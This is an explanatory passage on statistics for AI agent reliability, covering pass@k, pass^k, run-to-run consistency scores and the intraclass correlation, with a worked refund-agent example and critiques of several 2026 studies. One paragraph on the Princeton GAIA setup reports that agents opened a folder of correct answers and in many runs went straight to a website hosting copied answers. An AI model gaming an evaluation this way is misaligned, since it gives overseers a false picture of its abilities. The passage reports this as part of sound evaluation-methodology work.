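The shop might want to know how often its agent would succeed twenty times in a row. Ten runs don't contain a group of twenty, so the unbiased formula can't estimate this. The pass@k function in scorio, a software library for evaluating models, returns an error if k is larger than the number of runs. No other formula would be unbiased either, because the expected value of any score calculated from ten independent runs is a polynomial in p of degree at most ten, which can't equal p²⁰ for every value of p.

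The plug-in formula gives 0.413 for the shop's table, but this figure depends almost entirely on assuming that the four requests that succeeded in all ten runs have p = 1. If they each had p = 0.95, the figure would be 0.157, and there would still be about a 13% chance of all four succeeding in all ten runs. A prior makes the assumption explicit but doesn't remove it. For a request with ten successes in ten runs, the expected pass^20 is 0.35 under the uniform prior and 0.58 under the Jeffreys prior.

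Setting k equal to m simplifies the estimates. Pass@k becomes the share of tasks the agent solved at least once, and pass^k becomes the share it solved every time. *VitaBench* (2025) reports its scores this way, with four runs per task. On tasks that span several scenarios, Claude Opus 4.1 with extended thinking had an average success rate of 29%, a pass@4 of 56% and a pass^4 of 6%. A smaller k makes better use of the same runs, though, because when k equals m each task contributes only a 0 or a 1. A task with three successes out of four then counts the same towards pass^4 as a task with none.

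### Thinkingbox

*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest set of repeated runs on business tasks so far. Its benchmark, Thinkingbox, has 507 tasks in retail, travel, car insurance and two kinds of internal staff support. Each of 18 models ran 20 times on every task. A program compares the final database with the one correct result, so an agent fails if it leaves out a change, makes a wrong one or makes an extra one. For 30 of the tasks, a language model also checks the agent's last message. The simulated user's wording varies between runs, so the scores also reflect how well the agent handles different wording.

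The strict grading matters because, across 12 of the models, 81% of the failed runs ended normally after the agent had called a tool that changes records. A grader that checked only for a normal ending and such a call would have passed them.

| Model | pass@1 | pass@20 | Tasks passed in all 20 runs | In 1 to 19 runs | In none |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 79.1% | 241 (47.5%) | 160 | 106 |
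| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 91.1% | 128 (25.2%) | 334 | 45 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 71.0% | 231 (45.6%) | 129 | 147 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 93.9% | 68 (13.4%) | 408 | 31 |

The fourth column gives unbiased estimates of pass^20. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 have nearly the same success rate, but Claude Opus 5 had almost twice as many tasks that it passed every time. GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 differ even more. For most tasks, GPT-6 Astra either always passes or never does, so a company could find out which tasks it handles and give it only those. Kimi-K3 can pass nearly every task, but only occasionally, which is useful if someone can check the results and try again and a serious problem otherwise.

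#### Which estimate to report

Li and colleagues report the plug-in estimate for most models, so their pass^20 for GPT-5.4 is 30.6% instead of the unbiased 25.2%. They also label their 47.5% for Claude Opus 5 as plug-in, but it is exactly 241 out of 507, so it must be the unbiased estimate. The published gap between the two models is therefore too small.

The plug-in method was chosen because the unbiased estimate is zero for any task with fewer than k successes, which makes weak models hard to tell apart at k = 20. But the plug-in method gives a task with 19 successes in 20 runs a score of 0.36, which favours models with many near-perfect tasks. It puts Kimi-K3 ahead of Claude Opus 4.6, by 17.6% to 15.5%, although Claude Opus 4.6 passed 70 tasks every time and Kimi-K3 passed 68. Reporting the unbiased estimate at k = 5 would have distinguished weak models without adding a bias, since twenty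 runs are plenty for estimating success over groups of five.

#### Whether the rankings are stable

Statisticians have only recently begun to study the stability of pass^k rankings. Milletarì and Kundu cite an anonymous manuscript on the subject, *Are agent reliability rankings real?*, submitted to ICLR 2027. On Thinkingbox, whether an agent passes a given task in all twenty runs is a yes-or-no result, with a variance of at most 0.25. For 507 independent tasks, the standard deviation of the number passed in all twenty runs is therefore at most √(507 × 0.25), or about 11 tasks.

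The gap of 113 tasks between Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 is far too large to be due to chance. The gaps of ten tasks between Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra and two tasks between Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi-K3 could easily be due to chance. These comparisons apply only to these 507 tasks.

#### What fine-tuning changed

Li and colleagues also used Thinkingbox to train Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small open-weight model. They trained it with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful runs, on 187 tasks that are not in the benchmark. The model's success rate on the benchmark rose from 51.7% to 60.8%.

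Milletarì and Kundu compared the model before and after training. The differences in pass@5 and pass@20 were not statistically significant, so the trained model could solve roughly the same range of tasks as before. The estimates of pass^5 and pass^20 rose more noticeably, although the paper doesn't report a significance test for them. The pattern is still convincing, because if the success rate rises by nine points and the share of tasks the model can ever solve hardly changes, most of the gain must come from tasks it already solved some of the time.

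The choice of training tasks may partly explain this. Li and colleagues left out tasks that the original model almost never solved, so the training gave it little practice at anything new.

The improvement was also uneven. The observed success rate rose on 291 tasks, fell on 126 and stayed the same on 90. Many of these changes are noise, but 164 were significant at the 5% level, when chance alone would produce around 25. A company that updates its agent should therefore compare the results task by task.

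## Comparing outcomes, actions and costs across runs

Pass@k and pass^k count successes, so they don't show how else the runs of a task differ. The refund agent might succeed twice but take the steps in a different order the second time, or spend three times as much. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University score the agreement between runs separately for outcomes, actions and costs. The maximum score of 1 means that the runs are identical in that respect.

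### Outcomes

If an agent succeeds in a share p̂ = c/m of its runs on a task, its outcome consistency on that task is

(2p̂ − 1)²

Two runs of the same task score 1 if both succeed or both fail, and 0 if only one succeeds. The score for a set of tasks is the average over the tasks.

The formula rescales the chance that two runs end the same way, p² + (1 − p)². Doubling that chance and subtracting 1 gives (2p − 1)². An agent with p = 0.9 therefore has a true consistency of 0.64.

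Testers only have the estimate p̂, and squaring it makes the score too high on average. The expected score is

(2p − 1)² + 4p(1 − p)/m

because the expected value of a square is the square of the mean plus the variance, and the variance of 2p̂ − 1 is 4p(1 − p)/m. A task with p = 0.5 has a true consistency of 0, but with five runs it scores 0.2 on average. It can't score 0, because five runs can't split evenly. A three-to-two split scores 0.04 and a four-to-one split 0.36. One time in sixteen, all five runs agree by luck and the task scores 1.

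The shop's ten requests, with ten runs each, have an average score of 0.596. Multiplying this average by the number of runs, m, subtracting 1 and dividing by m − 1 removes the bias and gives (10 × 0.596 − 1)/9 = 0.551. Counting how many of the 45 pairs of runs agree on each request leads to the same number. Request 8, which succeeded in five runs, has a corrected score of −0.11. Testers should leave this score negative, because raising negative scores to zero would bring back part of the bias.

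#### The error in the preprint

The first version of the Princeton paper used a different formula, which Princeton University's *Methodology* page sets out. It divided the variance of a task's results by p̂(1 − p̂) and subtracted the ratio from 1. But p̂(1 − p̂) is itself the variance of pass-or-fail results, and the usual correction for small samples multiplies the numerator by m/(m − 1). For five runs with mixed results, the ratio was therefore always 1.25 and the score −0.25, which the software raised to 0. An agent that passed four runs out of five scored 0, the same as one that passed three. On the shop's table, this formula gives 0.4, which is the share of requests where all ten runs agreed.

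Four readers independently reported the error. The researchers fixed it by dividing by 0.25, the largest variance that any pass-or-fail task can have. On Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, a website with the study's current results, they blame the small-sample correction, which they also removed. That explanation is incomplete, because removing the correction alone would have made the ratio 1, and every task with mixed results would still have scored 0.

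With the new divisor, the small-sample correction would have removed the bias. The researchers dropped it because they wanted to describe the runs they observed, not estimate a wider population. That is reasonable while every agent has five runs per task, but without the correction, a score from five runs is not comparable with one from ten.

### Actions

Suppose the refund agent usually makes five tool calls: it checks identity, checks the policy, issues the refund, confirms it and closes the ticket. The table compares a run with these five calls to three possible second runs.

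| Second run | Action frequencies | Action order |
|---|---|---|
| Checks the policy before the identity | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Checks the policy twice in a row | 0.98 | 0.83 |
| Skips the identity check | 0.89 | 0.80 |

The frequency score is 1 minus the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how different two distributions are. If P and Q are an action's shares of the calls in the two runs, and M is the average of P and Q, the divergence is

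JSD = ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M)

summed over all the types of action. It equals the information, in bits, that one randomly chosen action gives about which of the two runs it came from. It is 0 if the runs have the same mix of actions and 1 if they have none in common. In the table's second row, each action makes up 1/5 of the usual run. In the other run, the policy check makes up 2/6 and each of the rest 1/6. The divergence is only 0.017.

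The order score is 1 minus the edit distance divided by the length of the longer sequence. Edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one sequence into the other. Swapping two neighbouring actions in a five-action run takes two edits, so the score is 1 − 2/5 = 0.60. Repeating the policy check takes one insertion and brings the longer run to six actions, so the score is 1 − 1/6 = 0.83.

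The run that skips the identity check gets a better order score than the run with the harmless swap, even though skipping the check could send money to an impostor. Both scores measure how much two runs differ, regardless of how much the difference matters. A shop that wants to know whether its agent ever pays without checking identity has to look for that directly.

The published definitions also vary. The formulas in the Princeton paper use the plain divergence and compare all pairs of runs, while the methodology page takes its square root and compares only successful runs. The square root alone lowers the frequency score for the skipped identity check from 0.89 to 0.67, so testers should state which formula they used.

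### Costs

Rabanser and colleagues measure how much resource use varies across runs with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. If one run costs 5 cents and another 15, the mean is 10, the standard deviation is 5 and the coefficient is 0.5. They average the coefficients for several resources, such as money, time and calls to the model, and the score is e to the power of minus that average. If money were the only resource counted, the score in this example would be e^−0.5, or about 0.61.

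This formula penalizes large swings surprisingly little. In the paper's example, a data-analysis agent uses 1,000 tokens and three tool calls in one run, and 50,000 tokens and 47 calls in the next. The coefficients of variation are 0.96 for tokens and 0.88 for calls, which gives a score of 0.40. If the standard deviation divides by the number of runs, the coefficient for two positive numbers is at most 1, so two runs can't score below 0.37 however much their resource use differs. The mean and maximum resource use are more useful for setting a budget.

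The paper and the methodology page also disagree about which runs to compare. The paper's appendix compares only successful runs, so that failures don't distort the results, whereas the web page includes every run. Comparing only successes makes sense for studying how much effort a solution takes, but the shop also pays for failed runs, and an agent stuck in a loop may be its most expensive problem.

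### The Princeton study

Rabanser and colleagues applied these scores to 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. Each model ran five times on every task, at temperature 0 where the provider allowed it. The tasks came from the airline part of τ-bench and from GAIA, a set of 165 questions that require web browsing, working with files and several steps of reasoning.

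#### Faults in the benchmarks

An audit by Cuadron and colleagues found errors in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, including wrong reference answers and ambiguous instructions, so the Princeton team used only the other 26. On these, nearly all the agents predicted their own success better and broke fewer rules than on the full set, but their consistency did not reliably improve. This is unsurprising, because an agent that fails a task every time due to a wrong reference answer is perfectly consistent on it.

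When the team audited its own scaffold for GAIA, it found that the agent could open the folder containing the correct answers. Some file paths also revealed which benchmark it was taking. In many runs, the agent went straight to a website that hosted a copy of the answers. The team removed the answers and the revealing names, and blocked the common answer sites. It also fixed a missing software import that had made the agent fail every task with an Excel spreadsheet. Access to the answers and the missing import can both make an agent look more consistent than it is, because the agent gets copied answers right every time and fails every time it needs the import.

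#### Results

With the corrected formula, the 15 agents' outcome consistency on the tracker ranges from 0.55 to 0.87. Removing the bias from having only five runs lowers the range to between 0.44 and 0.84. Two runs of the same task ended the same way 72% of the time for the least consistent agent and 92% for the most consistent. Rabanser and colleagues call outcome consistency low across all models. That seems harsh for the best ones, though a shop would still notice if one in twelve pairs of identical requests ended differently.

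A single τ-bench score is also imprecise. If scores vary between tasks as much as they do for the shop's requests, an average over 26 tasks has a standard error of about 0.08, so small differences between models could easily come from the choice of tasks.

The agents chose similar actions from run to run but varied the order more. On the tracker, consistency scores average 0.84 for action frequencies and 0.70 for action order. Rabanser and colleagues call this pattern "what but not when" and see it as a weakness in planning. But under their paper's formula, the frequency score for a pair of runs cannot be lower than the order score, because runs that need few edits to match must also share most of their actions. So only the size of the gap could be evidence about planning. If the formula used the square root of the divergence, the frequency score could be lower than the order score.

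The cost scores range from 0.68 to 0.81, which corresponds to a typical standard deviation of roughly 20% to 40% of the mean. Costs varied more on GAIA than on τ-bench, and for most models they became less predictable on GAIA's harder questions.

Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more because they have more ways of solving a task, but they did not test this. Part of the pattern may come from how consistency is calculated, since an agent that nearly always fails is also consistent. The tracker's least accurate agent, with a success rate of 16.7%, has an outcome consistency of 0.80. Similarly, an agent that succeeds 95% of the time must have a true consistency of at least 0.81, even if its failures fall on random tasks. The corrected formula therefore depends on accuracy, although the paper presents its measures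 as independent of it.

The study's main conclusion is that reliability has risen more slowly than accuracy. Reliability here is the average of an agent's consistency, its robustness to changed conditions and how well it predicts its own success. It improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. But progress in reliability is hard to compare with progress in accuracy because the scales differ. Robustness scores are already between 0.84 and 0.99, so they have little room to rise. The four most accurate agents on the tracker also have the four highest outcome consistency scores, so that part of reliability may be improving more than the average suggests.

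In late November 2026, the tracker had no model newer than GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, so it can't show whether the trend holds for GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5. Some newer evidence comes from *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), which tested 18 models, without tools, on questions that people find easy. The best five answered 96% to 98% correctly in a single attempt, but averaged 85.8% on a stricter score that required consistent success across closely related versions of a question.

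### Tool names and call details

The Princeton scores for actions compare the types of action an agent took, but not the details of each call, such as the amount of a refund. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, measured both. Six models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 3.3 70B, each ran ten times at temperature 1 on 19 office tasks, such as finding an email and scheduling a meeting with its sender. The tools were simulations that always returned the same result for the same input, so all the variation came from the models.

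The score for the sequence of tool names, which uses the edit-distance formula above, averaged 0.87. The score for call details averaged 0.69. For call details, Yagubyan lines up two runs step by step and divides the number of details that a pair of calls shares by the number of distinct details in the two calls. If one run refunds $60 on an order and another refunds $600 on the same order, the calls have three distinct details (the order number and the two amounts) and share only the order number, so the score is 1/3. Two confirmation emails to the same address with slightly different wording also score 1/3.

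Yagubyan concludes that agents reliably choose the same procedure but vary in how they fill in the details. The score definitions exaggerate this difference, because a step scores 0 for details whenever the two runs use different tools. If the refund agent checks the policy twice, every call after that comes one step later than in the usual run. Only the first two of the five compared steps match, so the details score is 0.40 even if every detail is identical, while the tool-name score is 0.83. Yagubyan acknowledges that the two scores overlap and that a better measure would separate them.

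In the study, combinations of model and task with a tool-name score of at least 0.90 succeeded 90.2% of the time, compared with 61.2% for the rest. The score for details did not correlate significantly with success. Yagubyan therefore recommends the tool-name score as a warning sign that testers can calculate without knowing the right answers.

Part of this relationship comes from the grading. A run had to use certain tools to count as correct, so a run that left one out both failed and differed from the runs that included it. The result also doesn't show that details are unimportant, because most differences in wording are harmless, and averaging them with a rare refund of the wrong amount can easily hide the error.

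About 60% of the divergences between runs began in the first two steps, but these tasks typically needed only two or three calls, so there were few later steps where runs could diverge. *Agentic Systems Need Multi-Run Evaluation* (Li, 2026) offers better evidence that early choices matter. It studies an agent that a company uses to answer questions about its product documentation. In ten runs on each of 739 questions, the agent found the right page at least once for 69.4% of the questions and every time for 50.9%. In 20.1% of the pairs of runs that diverged, the runs first differed in how many parallel searches the agent launched when it first tried to find documents.

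### Testing whether a change alters the path

If the shop rewords a request and the agent takes a different path, the new wording may not be the cause, since the path might have changed anyway. Raj, Krishna and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency as a Testable Property*, test whether paths differ more between two versions of a task than between repeats of the same version. They give each pair of runs a similarity from 0 to 1 and calculate a quantity called the squared maximum mean discrepancy:

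MMD² = (average similarity among the original runs) + (average similarity among the altered runs) − 2 × (average similarity between the two groups)

Suppose there are two runs of each version, and the similarity within each pair is 0.7. If runs from different versions are also 0.7 alike on average, the result is 0.7 + 0.7 − 1.4 = 0. If they are only 0.4 alike, the result is 0.7 + 0.7 − 0.8 = 0.6. The researchers average this result over all tasks and divide the average by its standard error. A ratio above about 1.64 is significant at the 5% level. An agent can be very erratic and still show no significant difference, as long as it is equally erratic with both versions.

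The calculation needs a similarity measure that is a valid kernel, meaning that it behaves like an inner product between vectors. Similarities based on ordinary edit distance are not generally guaranteed to do this. Raj and colleagues therefore use the global alignment kernel, which adds up contributions from every way of aligning two sequences, whereas edit distance depends only on the best alignment.

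The tests covered GPT-5-mini in the Codex scaffold and Kimi-K2 in the OpenHands scaffold, with three runs of each version of a task. Rewording the instructions usually hurt results less than changing the environment. When Kimi-K2 had to fetch descriptions of the SWE-bench Verified problems from an issue tracker, its success rate dropped to about 25%. It scored 0.93 for action frequencies but only 0.55 for action order. On a set of function-calling tasks that required XML instead of the more common JSON, it succeeded only 0.1% of the time because it kept writing invalid XML.

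The paper also reports significance tests for agreement in outcomes, but these are much less useful than the test for paths. They test whether the agent is perfectly consistent, which a single disagreement between runs disproves. An agent with ordinary run-to-run variation can still pass the test for paths.

Raj and colleagues also tried giving more weight to differences late in a run, reasoning that agents often explore at first but should have settled on a plan by the end. With one such weighting, GPT-5-mini's order score on the issue-tracker version of SWE-bench Verified rose from 0.58 to 0.74, because its runs differed mostly in the early steps. This weighting would suit the refund agent badly, because its identity check comes first and skipping it is the most dangerous change in the table above. The shop would do better to weight differences by action.

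### Whether varied paths are a fault

The reasons for wanting an agent to take the same steps in every run are mainly practical. Rabanser and colleagues argue that varied sequences make it harder to audit an agent, review its code or undo its changes, even if the final result is correct. A new sequence can also fail in new ways. For example, testers may have checked what happens if the refund system is down when the agent calls it after the identity check, but not when the agent calls it before the check.

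On the other hand, an agent that knows several ways to do a task can work around a broken tool or find a cheaper solution. A software bug often has several correct fixes, and in brainstorming, variety is the purpose. Rabanser and colleagues suggest leaving the action scores out of the overall consistency score where flexibility is useful.

The overall score gives equal weight to outcomes, actions and costs, and this weighting can change how agents compare. The tracker's most accurate agent, which succeeds 80.0% of the time, has an overall consistency of 0.77, while another agent with a success rate of 27.6% has 0.76. Their outcome consistency differs more, at 0.85 and 0.69, but the weaker agent's overall score is almost as high because its actions and costs vary less.

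As a compromise, Raj and colleagues propose sorting the runs into distinct strategies and measuring consistency within each one. This would avoid penalizing an agent for using two good strategies. When they tried this approach, they found that tool names alone were too coarse to show how the runs differed. In one example, the method counted two runs as identical because they called the same tool, even though only one filled in an optional setting.

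For the refund agent, a uniform path matters only where the order of steps is a requirement. The shop can specify that the identity check must come before the refund and that the confirmation must not go out until the payment has succeeded. A simple program can check every run against these rules, and the agent can vary the rest. The similarity scores are still useful for picking out unusual runs for a person to read, especially while the shop is discovering which rules it needs.

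## Test-retest reliability and the intraclass correlation

The shop also wants to know which requests its agent finds hard, so that it can fix those or hand them to a person. One run of each request gives a poor answer, because a failure may come from a hard request or from bad luck. The intraclass correlation (ICC) measures how well the results separate the requests despite the luck. It is the reliability coefficient of classical test theory, with tasks in the place of people and runs in the place of sittings:

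ICC = between-task variance / (between-task variance + within-task variance)

The between-task variance is the variance of p across tasks, and the within-task variance is the average of p(1 − p).

### Calculating the ICC

Testers estimate both variances from two quantities called mean squares. For n tasks with m runs each, they are

MSB = m × Σ (task's success rate − overall success rate)² / (n − 1)

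MSW = Σ (run's result − task's success rate)² / (n(m − 1))

where the first sum covers the tasks and the second covers every run. In the shop's table of ten requests, the squared differences between each request's success rate and the overall 73% add up to 0.961. The between-task mean square is therefore 10 × 0.961/9 = 1.068. The squared differences within requests add up to 10.1, which makes the within-task mean square 10.1/90 = 0.112.

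The second figure estimates the within-task variance directly. The first still contains run-to-run noise, because ten runs give only an approximate success rate for each request. That noise makes the observed rates more spread out than the true ones, by the within-task variance divided by m. Subtracting it gives a between-task variance of (1.068 − 0.112)/10 = 0.096, and the ICC is 0.096/(0.096 + 0.112) = 0.46. A single formula does the same job:

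ICC = (MSB − MSW) / (MSB + (m − 1) × MSW)

*A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research* (Koo and Li, 2016) prints m + 1 where this formula needs m − 1. The printed version gives 0.42 for the shop.

Psychometricians label this version ICC(1,1). The first 1 stands for a "one-way" model, which treats the repeats of a task as interchangeable, and the second means that the result describes a single run. Koo and Li note that clinical researchers rarely use the one-way model, because the same raters usually assess every patient, so a strict rater lowers every patient's score. An agent's runs normally have no such link across tasks, so the third run on the headphones has no special connection to the third run on the redirected order.

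If the provider updates the model halfway through testing, all later runs shift together. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, warn that the one-way ICC is misleading when repeats differ systematically like this. They suggest calculating two other versions, one that counts such shifts as error and one that ignores them. If all three nearly agree, the one-way version is safe to use. Testers can run this check if they have recorded which batch each run belongs to.

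### What 0.46 means

An ICC of 0.46 means that differences between requests account for 46% of the variance in single-run results, and luck for the other 54%. For pass-or-fail results, the ICC also shows how much more likely a second run is to pass if the first passed than if it failed. Suppose the shop runs a new request of the same general kind twice. The second run has about an 85% chance of passing if the first passed and about a 39% chance if the first failed. The ICC is the difference between these chances, 0.46.

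On the shop's ten requests, two runs of the same request end the same way about 78% of the time, so the intraclass correlation of 0.46 is not the rate at which the agent repeats itself. It is not the agent's success rate either.

Averaging several runs gives a steadier picture of each request. It leaves the between-task variance unchanged and divides the within-task variance by m, which leads to the Spearman-Brown formula:

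reliability of an m-run average = m × ICC / (1 + (m − 1) × ICC)

With ten runs and an ICC of 0.46, the reliability of the ten-run average is 0.89. If the shop repeated the whole test, the two sets of ten-run success rates should correlate at about 0.89. Averaging gives the shop a more reliable estimate of each request's success rate, but it doesn't make the agent more consistent, and each customer still gets one run. *Can We Trust AI-Inferred User States* (2026), which tests language models that classify users' states, likewise treats the single-run coefficient as the realistic one for a system that makes a single pass.

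Reliability also limits how strongly test results can correlate with anything else. Hedge and colleagues found a correlation of 0.52 between two tests of people's ability to hold back a response. Correcting for noise in both tests, by dividing the correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities, raised it to 0.90. If the shop wants to know whether its agent struggles with the same requests as its human staff, the correlation can't be expected to exceed √0.46 = 0.68 with one run per request, even if the staff's difficulty ratings are free of noise and match the agent's true success rates perfectly. With ten runs per request, the limit rises to 0.95. A weak correlation from single runs may therefore be due to having too few runs.

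### From the ICC to pass^2 and consistency

For pass-or-fail results, pass^2 and outcome consistency can both be calculated from the ICC and the average success rate M. A single run of a randomly chosen task passes with probability M, so the variance of its outcome is M(1 − M). Of this variance, ICC × M(1 − M) comes from differences between tasks, and (1 − ICC) × M(1 − M) comes from differences between runs of the same task.

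Pass^2 is the average of p² over the tasks, which is M² plus the between-task variance, so

pass^2 = M² + ICC × M(1 − M)

Outcome consistency is the average of (2p − 1)², which equals 1 minus four times the average of p(1 − p). That average is the within-task variance, so

outcome consistency = 1 − 4M(1 − M)(1 − ICC)

For the shop, these formulas give 0.62 and 0.57, and counting pairs of runs directly gives 0.62 and 0.55. The second values differ slightly because the ICC divides by n − 1 to estimate the spread in a wider population of requests, while the direct count describes only these ten.

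Mustahsan and colleagues, who proposed the ICC as a standard measure for agents, illustrate it with two evaluations that both have a success rate of 73% but have ICCs of 0.66 and 0.30. By the formulas above, the first has a pass^2 of 0.66 and an outcome consistency of 0.73, while the second has a pass^2 of 0.59 and an outcome consistency of 0.45. So the first agent is more consistent, as they say. Whenever two agents have the same success rate, the one with the higher ICC also has higher pass^2 and outcome consistency.

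The second formula also implies that outcome consistency can't be lower than the ICC, because 4M(1 − M) is never more than 1. *Continue or Restart?* (Srinivasan, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports ICCs between 0.713 and 0.815 for four combinations of model and scaffold, calculated from 147,002 recorded attempts to fix software problems. Two attempts at the same problem must therefore have ended the same way at least about 86% of the time.

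This high ICC can make software that tries to spot failing runs early look more capable than it is, since recognising a hard problem is enough to predict most failures. Srinivasan and colleagues trained several such predictors on the first part of each run. Even after 20,000 tokens, the predictors were no better than chance at telling successful attempts from failed ones on the same problem.

### The ICC on GAIA and FRAMES

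Mustahsan and colleagues calculated the ICC on the three difficulty levels of GAIA and on 50 questions from FRAMES, a benchmark that requires agents to find and combine facts from several documents. Most agents answered each question 64 times. The model o4-mini graded the answers, so any inconsistency in its grading also counts as within-task variance. The last two columns of the table were calculated from the published figures using the formulas above. The last column is the chance that an agent solves a question again after solving it once, M + ICC × (1 − M).

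| Questions | Model, with web search | Success rate | ICC | Outcome consistency | Chance of repeating a success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA level 1 (53) | GPT-4o | 22.7% | 0.561 | 0.69 | 66% |
| | GPT-5 | 62.3% | 0.774 | 0.79 | 91% |
| GAIA level 2 (86) | GPT-4o | 23.2% | 0.662 | 0.76 | 74% |
| | GPT-5 | 54.2% | 0.745 | 0.75 | 88% |
| GAIA level 3 (26) | GPT-4o | 6.6% | 0.304 | 0.83 | 35% |
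| | GPT-5 | 44.2% | 0.629 | 0.63 | 79% |
| FRAMES (50) | GPT-4o | 63.5% | 0.735 | 0.75 | 90% |
| | GPT-5 | 77.3% | 0.496 | 0.65 | 89% |

On the hardest GAIA questions, the ICC doubled from GPT-4o to GPT-5, and Mustahsan and colleagues conclude that GPT-5 is both more capable and more consistent. But outcome consistency fell from 0.83 to 0.63. GPT-4o scores higher on that measure because it fails these questions almost every time, so two of its runs nearly always agree. The ICC rose because a success by GPT-5 usually happens again, while a success by GPT-4o usually doesn't, and this improvement matters more to a user.

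They also recommend trusting a gain in accuracy only if the ICC rises with it. The FRAMES results show the flaw in this rule. GPT-5's success rate was 14 points higher than GPT-4o's, but its ICC was much lower, so the rule would reject the improvement even though GPT-5's pass^2 was also higher (68% compared with 57%). With only 50 questions, some of the gain may be luck, but checking that requires the uncertainty of the difference in success rates, which the ICC doesn't measure.

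#### The run noise left in the between-task variance

The paper's formula for the between-task variance is simply the variance of the tasks' observed success rates. It omits the subtraction described above, so the ICC comes out too high, especially with few runs. For the shop it would give 0.49 instead of 0.46. If the true value is ICC, the uncorrected formula gives roughly

(ICC + (1 − ICC)/m) / (1 + (1 − ICC)/m)

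Mustahsan and colleagues report that their estimates fell as they added runs and then levelled off. They advise 8 to 16 runs for structured tasks and at least 32 for complex ones. Most of the fall in their estimates comes from the missing correction. The table compares their estimates with those the expression above predicts from the 64-run result alone.

| Runs per question | GPT-4o, GAIA level 1: reported | Predicted | GPT-5, GAIA level 3: reported | Predicted |
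|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.648 | 0.638 | 0.686 | 0.686 |
| 4 | 0.614 | 0.602 | 0.658 | 0.659 |
| 8 | 0.587 | 0.581 | 0.636 | 0.643 |
| 16 | 0.574 | 0.570 | 0.631 | 0.635 |
| 64 | 0.561 | 0.561 | 0.629 | 0.629 |

The other GAIA results fit about as well, except for GPT-4o on level 3, where the predicted ICC for two runs is 0.48 and the reported one is 0.43. With the correction, even two runs per question give an ICC that is about right on average, and more runs only make it more precise. So the recommended numbers of runs mainly show how many runs it takes for the uncorrected noise to become negligible, which is more when noise makes up more of the variance.

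#### Standard errors that are too small

The paper's formula for the standard error of the success rate, √(M(1 − M)/(nm)), wrongly treats 64 runs of one question as if they were runs of 64 different questions. For GPT-4o on GAIA level 1, this formula would give a margin of about 1.4 percentage points either way. The margin in the paper's results table is 8.7 points, which matches a calculation based on the spread of the 53 questions' success rates. The published intervals are therefore sound, but a reader who uses the printed formula will get intervals about six times too narrow.

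The printed standard error for the ICC has a similar fault. It shrinks towards zero as testers add runs, even with only a handful of tasks. More runs can establish how hard each of those tasks is, but not how much difficulty varies across the wider population of tasks. With very many runs, the usual large-sample formula becomes approximately ICC × (1 − ICC) × √(2/(n − 1)), where n is the number of tasks. To reach the paper's target of 0.03 with an ICC of 0.5, a tester would need about 140 tasks, however many times the agent attempts each one. The formula assumes roughly normal scores, so it is only a guide for pass-or-fail results.

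### The effect of task difficulty

The main objection to the ICC as a measure of consistency is that it depends on how much the tasks differ in difficulty. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time on every task therefore has an ICC of 0, and the ICC is undefined for an agent that never fails. Estimates for the 90% agent will often be negative, because chance can make the between-task mean square smaller than the within-task mean square.

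An ordinary improvement can have the same effect. Suppose the shop's two hardest requests used to succeed in three runs out of ten and one run out of ten. The shop fixes them so that each now succeeds in nine out of ten, and nothing else changes.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 73% | 87% |
| Within-task variance | 0.112 | 0.099 |
| Outcome consistency (corrected) | 0.55 | 0.60 |
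| ICC | 0.46 | 0.15 |

The agent is better and slightly more consistent, but its ICC has fallen by two thirds because the requests are now more alike. A manager who required a minimum ICC for new releases would have blocked this one.

Psychologists call this problem the reliability paradox. Hedge and colleagues gave students the flanker task twice. In this task, people press a key to show which way an arrow points while the arrows around it point the same way or the opposite way. People respond more slowly when the arrows conflict, and the usual score is the size of this slowdown. In the first group of students, the slowdown had an ICC of only 0.40, while the response time with matching arrows had an ICC of 0.74. Yet the slowdown had a smaller typical error, 15 milliseconds against 24. Experimenters subtract one response time from the other because this removes most of the differences between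 fast and slow people, but a score that varies little between people tends to have a low ICC.

Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, report a similar pattern for agents, though their ICC compares different configurations of an agent on one task. They tested agents that had to find and operate specialist scientific models, running each of 432 configurations five times. The configurations differed in the instructions, time limit and underlying model. When the task was to estimate the redshift of galaxies from images, the standard deviation between runs was 85% of the gap between a trivial score and the specialist model's score. On a set of astronomy questions, it was 18%. But the ICC was slightly higher for the noisier galaxy task, at 0.33 compared with 0.29.

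The astronomy scores had little spread because nearly every run relied on the same weak specialist model. When the researchers excluded runs that did no better than a trivial answer, the ICC on that task fell to 0.07. Wiedmann and colleagues point out that combining tasks with different average scores can instead raise the ICC above its value on any one of them, so they subtract each task's average first.

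### Cut-offs from other fields

For studies with at least 30 varied subjects and three raters, Koo and Li suggest calling an ICC below 0.5 poor, 0.5 to 0.75 moderate, 0.75 to 0.9 good and above 0.9 excellent. Mustahsan and colleagues apply these labels to agents, and *Logarithmic Scores, Power-Law Discoveries* (2026) applies them to panels of AI judges. But Koo and Li wrote for clinicians who take measurements such as the curvature of a patient's spine. They say there are no standard values for acceptable reliability, and that a low ICC may reflect little variation among the people measured.

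Hedge and colleagues cite a different convention, in which 0.4 is moderate, 0.6 good and 0.8 excellent. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), another study of AI judges, calls everything below 0.60 "poor to moderate". The shop's 0.46 is poor or moderate depending on which convention it adopts.

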